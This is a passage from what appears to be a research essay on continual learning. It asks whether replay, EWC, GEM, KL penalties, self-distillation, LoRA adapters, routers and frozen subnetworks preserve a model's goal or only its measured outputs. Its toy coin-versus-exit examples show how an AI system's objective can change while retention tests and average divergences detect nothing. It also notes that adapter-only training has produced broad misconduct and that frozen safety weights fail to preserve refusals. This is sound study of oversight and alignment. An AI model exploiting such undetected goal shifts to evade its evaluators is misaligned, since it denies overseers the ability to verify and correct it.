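plus a constant. This gets smaller as $\beta$ shrinks, so training drives $\beta$ to zero even if the model could still produce the old outputs perfectly. If a tenth of the training data are old examples, the best $\beta$ becomes a tenth. The paper also considers the case where the old behaviour survives but its content shifts. In both cases, however, "old behaviour" means a known distribution of outputs, and the analysis has no place for two goals that would produce the same one.

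Gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses the same stored examples differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, worry that a network trained repeatedly on a small memory will simply memorise it. They also reject distillation, because freezing old predictions stops the network from getting better at old tasks. Their rule is that the loss on each memory may fall but must not rise:

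$$\min_\theta\;\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta,\mathcal{M}_k)\le\ell(f_\theta^{\,t-1},\mathcal{M}_k)\;\text{ for all } k<t$$

where $f_\theta^{\,t-1}$ is the network as it stood before the current task $t$. In practice, they enforce this one step at a time. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new example and $g_k$ the gradient on memory $k$. If $\langle g,g_k\rangle\ge 0$ for every memory, a small step that helps the new task should not hurt the old ones, and the network takes it. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces $g$ with the closest gradient $\tilde g$ that satisfies all the inequalities.

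On 20 tasks with digits rotated by different angles, a network that saw each example once averaged 86% accuracy with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with no protection. On a harder set of 20 image tasks, GEM's accuracy rose from 49% with 200 stored examples to 65% with 5,120.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest interpreting GEM as learning the correlations that all tasks share. They present this as an advantage because such correlations are more likely to be causal. The advantage is smaller if the designers' goal depends on a correlation that the new task lacks.

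### The coin and the exit

A learner with two weights is enough to show how this can happen. As in CoinRun, there is a coin and an exit. Let $c$ be +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $r$ do the same for the exit. The learner computes a score for going right,

$$s = a\cdot c + b\cdot r$$

and goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. In old levels the coin and the exit are always on the same side, so $c = r$, and the target score is +1 or −1 for that side. The learner starts with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. It gets every old level exactly right, and when the coin is on the left and the exit on the right, its score is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so it goes to the coin.

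New levels have no coin, so $c = 0$, and the target is the side of the exit. The learner's score there is in the right direction but only 0.1 in size, so training on squared error pushes $b$ up towards 1.

With replay, the old levels require $a + b = 1$ and the new ones require $b = 1$, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The outputs on the old levels are unchanged, but when the coin is on the left and the exit is on the right, the score is now +1, so the learner goes to the exit as confidently as it acts on any old level.

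EWC with the full Fisher matrix gives the same result. If the loss is half the squared error, the matrix on the old levels has a 1 in every entry, because $c$ and $r$ always match. The penalty comes to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(\Delta a+\Delta b)^2$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes in the two weights. Lowering $a$ by 0.9 while raising $b$ by 0.9 costs nothing, however large $\lambda$ is. GEM's constraint also permits exactly this solution. With small steps, its projection turns each push on $b$ into a smaller push on $b$ and an equal and opposite one on $a$.

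The diagonal version instead uses the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\Delta a^2+\Delta b^2)$, so lowering $a$ has no benefit, and it stays at 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, $b$ settles halfway between 0.1 and 1, at 0.55.

| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Old level, both on the right | New level, exit on the right | Coin left, exit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new levels | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
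| New levels, no protection | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Replay or full-Fisher penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Diagonal-Fisher penalty, strength 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

The learner trained with the diagonal penalty has an error of 0.45 on the old outputs, so a metric that compares those outputs with their targets would rank it below replay. Yet it is the only one of the three trained learners that still goes to the coin.

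Protecting the old outputs even made the learner switch goals more decisively. Without any protection, the coin's weight stays at 0.9 because training on levels without a coin doesn't change it, and the learner prefers the exit by only 0.1. With replay, a larger $b$ makes the scores on the old levels too high. The easiest correction is to lower $a$, so the coin loses its influence.

The general point is that changes which leave old outputs the same are unprotected. For the full Fisher matrix one can see this from the formula. With $\Delta$ for the whole set of weight changes,

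$$\Delta^\top F\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\,y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

which is zero whenever the change has no first-order effect on outputs for old inputs. A better approximation to the full matrix forgets less for the same reason that it leaves these directions free. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* reports a method whose forgetting matches that of the full Fisher matrix. If the coin example is any guide, such progress could remove some accidental protection that the cruder diagonal provided.

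An ideal Bayesian learner would have the same problem. From the old levels, it could learn only that $a + b$ is close to 1. If it began with no preference among the weights, the new levels would then lead it to favour the exit. That conclusion is sensible given that one rule produced both sets of targets, and it is a mistake only if the designers wanted the coin.

The example is constructed, and it depends on a linear model and squared error. Squared error penalizes a score of 1.9 as much as a score of 0.1, which is why replay has to push the coin's weight down. A loss that penalized only scores on the wrong side would have required no change, since 0.1 already points to the exit. The result for the diagonal penalty also depends on the penalty's strength, and below 0.125 that learner goes to the exit too. In a deep network, weight changes that look harmless to the old task often aren't. Kirkpatrick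 and colleagues' noise test on Breakout found damage where the Fisher information predicted none, so a deep network might not be able to swap goals as cleanly as a model with two weights can. The example shows that these constraints permit a complete change of goal, but not how often training produces one.

Replay could keep the learner going to the coin if the memory also held levels with the coin on the left and the exit on the right, labelled with the learner's original score of −0.8. If all three kinds of level counted equally, training would end at $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.4$, and the learner would still go to the coin on the added levels, with a score of −0.5. It would do somewhat worse on the old and new levels, because two weights cannot fit all three kinds exactly.

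### Staying close to the starting model

These methods were developed when a model had only a few old tasks. A language model has too many to list, and developers who adapt one often don't have its original training data. Much current work therefore aims to limit forgetting using only the new task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn reward. They fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less performance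 on unrelated benchmarks.

To find out why, they built a small test in which they could train to completion many times over. A network learnt to classify digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of outputs were perfect. The best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing was

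$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ the model after it. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same kind of curve explained 71% in the language models. In the small network, the change in the weights scaled by their Fisher information, which is close to what EWC penalises, explained only 58%.

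Shenfeld and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from answers the model is already fairly likely to give, and so tends to reach the solution nearest its starting point. They prove a version of this for simple rewards and a restricted class of models. They also worked out which correct labels for the digit task were closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far the model moves from its starting point matters more than which algorithm is used.

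Later evidence on the link between KL divergence and forgetting is mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. However, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was a moderate 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each combination of model and task had only six data points.

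Luo and colleagues object more directly that a KL divergence on the new task is computed on the wrong inputs. They trained models that read images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning forgot a great deal. Adding the usual KL penalty, which covers only the current task's inputs, slowed learning at every model size and did not reliably improve retention, although it raised the four-billion-weight model's average final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%.

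Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization, derives from EWC. It uses how far each weight moved during a task as an easily computed stand-in for its Fisher information. After each task it marks the weights that moved most, and during later tasks it penalises further movement in them. Average final accuracy on the same model rose to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best rival method. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Divergence on old-task inputs also stayed much lower than with the rival method. Continual Policy Optimization therefore preserves old behaviour better than a penalty on new inputs does, but the coin example applies to it just as it does to EWC. Its approximation is diagonal, and any protection it gives to an untested goal would be incidental.

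### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often a developer has only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question $x$ together with an expert's demonstration $c$. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each step of that answer:

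$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

In practice, reversing the order of the two distributions worked better. The loss uses no old data. Forgetting is limited because the teacher, which is the model given a demonstration, still answers much as the model usually does. On a tool-use task, the teacher solved every problem, while the model without demonstrations solved 42%. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A single model trained by distillation from such a teacher learnt three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones.

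The paper also shows that this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, $\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_k$ is the current model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $c$ the demonstration. The reward is high for answers that the demonstration makes more likely. Training on it assumes that how a demonstration changes the model's behaviour reflects what the expert intended. The researchers checked that the teacher's answers were right and read 50 of its chains of reasoning, which is good evidence that the teacher is competent. But a demonstration in which the coin lies at the exit fits two intentions, getting the coin and reaching the exit, and a teacher with either one could succeed on every such level.

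Student models also pick up unintended habits from the teacher. Some began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." because the teacher had been given a text, even though they had not. Ignoring the first few words of each answer during training fixed the problem, but Shenfeld and colleagues call this fix a heuristic.

Self-distillation methods differ mainly in the information they give the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes one method that gives it the correct answer and another, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), that gives it feedback such as error messages. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after the other. It learnt faster than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reaching 56% on mathematics where GRPO reached 45%. After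 all four stages, its mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, compared with 49% for the starting model. When the teacher followed the student more quickly, performance fell almost to zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

Both methods train on the model's own answers, so this alone cannot prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues prove that SDPO's target is always at least as far from the starting model as the closest model with the same success rate. The teacher is given one solution, and it pulls the student towards that solution's wording and steps even when others would have worked equally well.

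Tasks very similar to the training task improved, as did most very different ones, and the largest drops came in between. After training on mathematics, for example, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 63% to 59%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are close enough for the new training to affect them but not close enough to benefit. Conflict tests may often fall in this middle range, since they closely resemble the training situations but call for a different action. The experiments measured accuracy, so this is only a conjecture.

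### When a small KL divergence limits a change of goal

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance an old task can lose:

$$|\eta_{old}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{old}(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)}$$

$\tilde\pi$ is the model before the new training and $\pi$ is the model after it. $\eta_{old}$ is the average reward on the old task, and $B$ is the range of possible rewards. $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's questions.

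The proof also applies to tasks that are not old. For example, the same inequality holds for a set of conflict tests with a reward of 1 for going to the coin and 0 for anything else. If each test is a single choice and the average divergence on these tests is 0.02, the share of choices in favour of the coin can change by at most ten percentage points. A small KL divergence therefore limits a change of goal, provided it is measured in situations where the goals disagree.

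A small divergence on other inputs guarantees much less. In the coin example, if each score is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared change in the score. On the new levels, the divergence is 0.405 for both the learner trained with replay and the one trained with no protection. With the coin on the left and the exit on the right, it is still 0.405 for the unprotected learner but 1.62 for the one with replay. Any learner with $b = 1$ has the same divergence on the new levels, whatever its value of $a$, so choosing the solution with the smallest divergence there does not determine how the learner responds to the coin.

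Like a retention score, an average divergence can hide a reversal even when the inputs include conflicts. Suppose a model chooses the coin 99% of the time before training and 1% of the time after. The divergence on that choice is about 4.5. If only one input in a thousand involves that choice and nothing else changes, the average is 0.0045, far smaller than the divergences Shenfeld and colleagues measured for their teacher and for ordinary fine-tuning.

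Long answers also weaken the guarantee. An average divergence of 0.02 per token tightly limits the change in a single choice, but over 100 tokens the bound allows the reward to change by its entire range. Where the original model gave two options nearly equal probability, a tiny divergence is enough to reverse their order. Moving from 51% in favour of the coin to 49% requires a divergence of less than 0.001, yet a system that always takes its most likely action would go from always choosing the coin to never choosing it.

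The model from which divergence is measured also matters. Continual Policy Optimization pulls the weights towards their values after the previous task, and in self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student, so small steps can add up. With the bell curves of the coin example, ten equal shifts in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01 from the model before it, produce a divergence of 1 from the original. Measuring from the original model would reveal this, but would also hold the model back from learning.

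Divergence on the new task might still predict changes in goals. In *RL's Razor*, it predicted losses on unrelated benchmarks, although no theorem connects the two. The experiments do not settle whether it also predicts changes in goals. *RL's Razor* and the self-distillation paper used the same six benchmarks for their language models, which cover common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. The closest to a conflict test is TruthfulQA, whose questions separate true answers from popular misconceptions, but the self-distillation paper's main measure of forgetting averages it with the other five.

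## Why frozen subnetworks and adapters do not guarantee a preserved goal

Penalties and replay discourage harmful changes to a network but leave all of its weights free to move. Freezing methods lock some or all of the old weights and put the new learning elsewhere. Even if the weights behind the old behaviour cannot change, the goal may still change, depending on what reaches the frozen weights, what the new parts add to their output, and which parts act in a given situation.

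### What each method freezes and adds

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give each task its own network, which they call a column. They train the first column on the first task and freeze it. For the second task they add a column with random starting weights, and each of its layers can also read the first column's features. In general, layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

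$$v_{k,i}=f\Big(W_{k,i}\,v_{k,i-1}+\sum_{m=1}^{k-1}U_{k,m,i}\,v_{m,i-1}\Big)$$

where $v_{k,i}$ is that layer's output, $W$ holds the column's own weights, $U$ holds the connections from older columns, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Signals pass only from old columns to new ones, so nothing a new column learns can affect an old one.

In reinforcement learning, each column is a separate policy. Rusu and colleagues do not assume that the tasks are compatible, and allow that they may be adversarial. A new column can use old features for a different purpose. When the researchers added a column for a mirror-image version of the video game Pong, it reused the original column's visual features but had to relearn most of the layer that combines them. At test time, someone has to supply a task label to select which column acts.

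*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. It trains the network on the first task, sets the smallest half or three-quarters of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the rest to recover accuracy, and freezes them. It then trains the zeroed weights on the next task, which can also use the frozen ones. For each task, it stores a mask recording which weights that task uses. Applying a task's mask at test time switches off the weights trained for later tasks.

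Mallya and Lazebnik started with a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing half the weights raised its ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%. That error stayed the same while the network learnt to recognise bird species, car models and kinds of flower. With another method, called "learning without forgetting", the ImageNet error ended at 39.2%.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is now a common way to adapt language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn a correction to it:

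$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapter has no effect until training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an adapter took up 35 megabytes, while a full copy of the model took up 350 gigabytes. Developers can therefore store an adapter for each task and swap them as needed.

| Method | What stays frozen | What a new task adds | What the system needs at test time |
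|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | All earlier columns | A column that can read the earlier ones | Which column to use |
| PackNet | The weights earlier tasks kept after pruning | New values for the freed weights | Which mask to apply |
| LoRA | The whole original model | A small correction to some weight matrices | Which adapter to apply, if any |

### Three guarantees

The claim that freezing preserves the old model could mean three things. Let $\phi$ be the frozen weights, $u(x)$ the signals that reach them when the whole system receives input $x$, and $g_\phi$ the function they apply to those signals. A prime marks the system after further training.

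| Guarantee | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | $\phi'=\phi$ | The stored numbers are the same |
| Fixed function | $g_\phi(u'(x))=g_\phi(u(x))$ for every $x$ | The frozen part gives the same output whenever the system gets the same input |
| Fixed choices | $\pi'(\cdot\mid x)=\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ for every $x$ | The whole system acts as it did before |

Fixed choices, if they hold in untested situations too, preserve the behavioural objective by definition. Freezing by itself guarantees only fixed weights.

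### When the inputs to the frozen part change

Suppose a frozen neuron multiplies its input by 3. If training elsewhere in the network changes that input from 2 to −2, the neuron's output changes from 6 to −6 even though its weight stays the same. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, argue that this is why simply freezing a network's most important neurons fails. Before training starts, their method, DEFT, cuts every connection from a trainable neuron into a frozen one. It keeps the connections from frozen neurons into trainable ones, so the trainable neurons can still use the frozen neurons' outputs.

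Mallya and Lazebnik also tried removing whole filters, the pattern detectors in an image network. This kept the old filters' outputs fixed without masks at test time. However, they could remove only about 30% of the filters without substantially reducing accuracy, which left room for just one extra task.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested how much it matters to cut a frozen core off from the trainable weights. An isolated core is a set of frozen neurons that no trainable weight can influence, while an exposed core still receives signals from parts of the network that are changing. Aguilar trained VGG-8, a small image network, on 20 classes of everyday images, then retrained it to read digits from photographs of house numbers, and repeated this for 20 combinations of classes and random seeds. Aguilar chose the core by removal-value (a score for how much a neuron contributes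 compared with the rest of its layer), by DEFT's own rule, or at random.

| How Aguilar chose the frozen 70% | Old-task accuracy, isolated core | Old-task accuracy, exposed core |
|---|---|---|
| Removal-value | 57.33% | 5.58% |
| DEFT's rule | 52.11% | 5.08% |
| At random | 8.69% | 6.99% |

Accuracy on the digits was between 80% and 82% in every case. Guessing among 20 classes gives 5% accuracy, so freezing 70% of the neurons while leaving their inputs open preserved almost nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning with no frozen neurons, at a twentieth of the learning rate, retained 32.56%. In Mobahi and Bartlett's version of the transfer, elastic weight consolidation retained 6.74%, no better than an exposed core.

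Fixing what a core computes is not enough either. Aguilar cut the incoming connections to the random isolated core so that later training could not change its function, yet old-task accuracy was only 8.69%. The cuts may have damaged the core at the start, and a random selection probably leaves out many neurons that the old task needs. An isolated core protects a behaviour only if it contains the computation that produces it. A developer who chooses the core by its contribution on old-task data has no particular reason to include neurons that matter only in conflict tests.

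Parts of a language model are harder to isolate. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer takes its input from a shared running representation, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A frozen neuron therefore receives signals that trainable parts keep changing. Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B and measured retention as its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 0.25. Retention was 0.577 before training and 0.263 after full fine-tuning. With all the attention weights frozen, which control how information moves between words, retention was 0.356. Freezing a further 35.2% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, chosen to limit the disturbance, raised it to 0.502. The model learnt about 99% of the facts in each case.

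Aguilar also traced the changes in the frozen neurons' inputs to their sources. In runs with a frozen core in the feed-forward layers, about 49% of the change came from attention and 27% from trainable feed-forward neurons. The remaining 24% came from other frozen neurons, whose outputs had shifted because their own inputs had changed. All of these experiments measure performance and do not test whether the model's goal was preserved.

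### When an adapter changes the output

An adapter can reverse a system's choices even when the frozen part works exactly as before. In the coin-and-exit calculation, the learner began with a weight of 0.9 on the coin and 0.1 on the exit. Suppose a developer freezes both weights and trains an adapter that comes to −0.9 and +0.9:

$$(0.9,\;0.1)+(-0.9,\;0.9)=(0,\;1)$$

These are the weights that replay produced. On old levels, where the coin and the exit are on the same side, the adapter's two contributions cancel and every score is unchanged. With the coin on the left and the exit on the right, the frozen base still gives −0.8, which favors going to the coin. The adapter adds 1.8, so the total is +1 and the learner goes to the exit. The system now has a different goal, although the base's weights and function are unchanged.

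Replay of old levels would push an adapter towards this solution, just as it pushed the full weights. Even without replay, LoRA's structure can change the goal. For this learner, $B$ is a single number that starts at zero, and $A$ is a pair of random numbers, one for the coin and one for the exit. New levels contain no coin, so training never adjusts the coin's number in $A$. But training does change $B$ to fit the exit, and because $B$ multiplies both numbers, this also changes the learner's weight on the coin.

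If $A$ starts at (−1, 1), training in small steps ends with weights of about 0.17 on the coin and 1 on the exit, and the learner goes to the exit when the two conflict. If $A$ starts at (1, 1), the weights end at about 1.63 and 1, and the learner still goes to the coin. Both learners go the right way on every old level and fit the new levels perfectly, but the randomly chosen sign of $A$'s first entry determines which goal they end up with. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same levels would not have changed the coin's weight. Real adapters contain many more numbers, so a single starting value would rarely matter this much, but the low-rank form still links changes that full fine-tuning could make separately.

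In real models, adapters on a frozen base can reduce performance on old tasks. When Aguilar used LoRA to teach the invented facts to another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, retention fell from 0.642 to 0.572. The loss was larger in a vision model that learnt to recognise objects from 3D point clouds. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 0.728 to 0.373 when the same adapter was active for both kinds of input. Adding neurons to each feed-forward layer of the frozen model instead kept image accuracy at 0.725. Some additions therefore barely affect old performance, but freezing the base does not guarantee this. Researchers have also produced broad misconduct in language models by training only an adapter.

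### When nobody supplies a label

A developer can avoid this interference by switching the adapter off for old tasks, but this requires a way to identify those tasks. Benchmarks often include task labels, which deployed systems usually lack.

The simplest approach is to leave every adapter on. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) criticises an earlier method, O-LoRA, for doing this, because adapters trained for one task then distort answers on another, which "reintroduces forgetting despite the frozen parameters".

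The alternative is a router, a component that infers from the input which adapter to use. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) trains one adapter per task and freezes it. Its router compares the image and text of each input with a stored average for each task, and converts the similarities into weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1. A layer with input $z$ then computes

$$h=W_0z+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\alpha_k(x)\,B_kA_kz$$

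Because later training cannot overwrite an old adapter here, the paper attributes any remaining gap between inferred and true labels mainly to choosing and combining the adapters badly.

That gap can be large. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) compares its router with the true task label on three image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with the true label | Accuracy with the router |
|---|---|---|
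| CIFAR-100 | 96.90% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.15% | 73.33% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 89.81% | 86.99% |

Every test image in these benchmarks belongs to one of the tasks the system has learnt, so there is a right answer for the router to find. A conflict test may not belong to any of them. A level with the coin on the left and the exit on the right contains a coin, like the old levels, but its exit is where it might be in a new one. If a router gives the adapter from the previous example a weight of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the learner's score on this level is

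$$-0.8+1.8\,\alpha$$

The system goes to the exit whenever $\alpha$ is above 4/9. On old levels, the score is exactly right for every value of $\alpha$, so retention tests cannot detect a router that uses the wrong module. New levels reward an $\alpha$ close to 1. A router that always selected the adapter would therefore pass every test on old and new levels, and the system would go to the exit in every conflict.

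Freezing the router's parameters would not fully solve this, because each new task adds another adapter to route to. The routing weights in the formula above must sum to 1, so any weight on a new adapter reduces the total for the old ones. An input that once activated only an old adapter could then get a mixture, even though no stored parameter or average had changed.

### Whether safety has weights of its own

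If a model's safe conduct depended on a small, separate set of weights, developers could freeze those and train the rest. In an early test of this approach, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that freezing the regions most critical to safety did not reliably preserve refusals under further training (*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*).

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space (particular combinations of weight changes) that affect safety and little else. They compared five Llama and Qwen models before and after alignment training to find the directions in which the weights had moved most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with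 keeping random directions, this raised mathematics accuracy more in the first case and harmfulness more in the second, which suggests that the directions were not specific to safety.

They also tried the reverse, training on data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics and then removing those directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster than it did with random directions. Harmful and useful prompts also produced overlapping patterns of activity inside the models. The study looked only for linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in some more complicated way.

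A more recent result suggests that the effect of freezing weights depends on the coordinates used to represent them. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and scored it against four kinds of attack, with lower scores being safer. The model scored 53.84 with nothing frozen, and 33.95, 21.44 and 18.43 with the most safety-relevant 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights frozen. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity on harmful requests paired with refusals, and rewrote its weight matrices in terms of the directions in which that activity varied most. Freezing 10% of the numbers in these coordinates gave a score of 14.67, safer than freezing half of the original weights.

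This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because a direction can matter a great deal for refusals and for other things too. It does mean that when freezing individual weights fails to protect safety, it may be partly because of a poor choice of what to freeze.

When the coin and the exit are on opposite sides, the learner's choice depends only on $a-b$, where $a$ is the coin's weight and $b$ is the exit's. Freezing $a$ at 0.9 does not guarantee that the learner keeps choosing the coin, because training on new levels can raise $b$ to 1 and send it to the exit. If a developer instead froze $a-b$ at 0.8, fitting the new levels would raise $a$ to 1.8 and $b$ to 1, and the learner would still go to the coin.

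However, finding that direction requires the right data. On old levels the coin and exit always match, so only the sum $a+b$ affects the outputs. A method that chose its coordinates from old levels would freeze the sum and leave the difference free to change, with the same result as replay. Kim and colleagues chose their coordinates from harmful requests and refusals. This helps preserve refusals of similar requests, but two models could refuse all of those requests and still differ on other kinds of requests.

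### What freezing does guarantee

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the old function exactly on every input, including conflict tests that nobody has run. Hu and colleagues point out that even after merging the adapter into the model, a developer can recover $W_0$ by subtracting $BA$. Keeping the two separate avoids any rounding error. Penalties and replay offer no way to restore the old function unless the developer has saved a copy of the old weights. However, removing the adapter also removes the new skill. In the coin example, the learner goes back to preferring the coin, and its score on new levels drops back to 0.1.

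With full isolation and correct task labels, a system can learn a new skill and keep its old behaviour. The first column of a progressive network gives the same outputs after the tenth task as after the first, in both tested and untested situations. PackNet guarantees the same for the pruned network but not for the original, because pruning and retraining happen before the freeze and could change the network's choices in untested situations while barely affecting accuracy.

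"Progressive Neural Networks" (Rusu et al.) freezes each old column, which preserves that column's goal whether it is the intended one or a proxy. Freezing does not constrain the goals of new columns. One column could seek the coin and the next could seek the exit, in which case the task label determines which goal the system pursues.

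## How earlier training stages shape the goals learnt later

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same weights at every stage instead of separate columns, so one might expect an agent trained on one goal and then another to pursue only the second. Brown and Young tested this on their maze agents.

### Two goals in sequence

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid with one goal object. The agent earns 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. A program generates a new maze every time. There are 12 possible goal objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

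Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the image, so blue would have duplicated red. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. The second stage was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty, replay or frozen weights to protect the first goal.

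The researchers then tested all 108 agents on the 276 pairs of objects, some of which had a colour or shape that never appeared in a training goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They summarised the choices by giving each object a score $V$, fitted in the same way as chess ratings:

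$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

An object with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Scores like these could easily have failed to fit, because no set of scores can reproduce the choices of an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. But scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. That figure is an average over a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and it excludes near-ties.

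To measure how much the agents valued each feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with that feature. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learnt to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature instead. An old goal can therefore persist through later training that does nothing to preserve it.

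When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learnt in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The first agent already tended to go to red things, so it could earn reward in the second stage without learning much about crosses. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. Once an animal has learnt that a light signals food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

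The order of the goals matters when they share a feature. Agents often valued the cross shape much less when it came second in training than when it came first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing their order had no strong effect.

Brown and Young reported the agents' choices between pairs of objects and the reward earned during training, but not how well the agents did on their first goal after the second stage. Their experiment shows that an agent's goals depend on its training history. Without a retention score, it doesn't show a goal changing while performance on the old task held steady.

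### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The real network has 4.8 million weights. The model replaces them with ten numbers, $w$, and trains those numbers as if they were the agent. The value of an object is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where $\phi$ contains a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for every other feature. The matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn about each feature and how much learning about one affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$.

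In each stage, the model adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, weighted by $\tau$, rewards some randomness and so stops $p$ from approaching 1. Together they push the goal's value to $1/\tau$ and no further. If the goal's value was $v_{old}$ at the start of the stage, the result is

$$w_{new}=w_{old}+\frac{1/\tau-v_{old}}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi$$

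How much a goal's value changes depends on how far it is from its target, so the agent learns less when it already partly values the goal.

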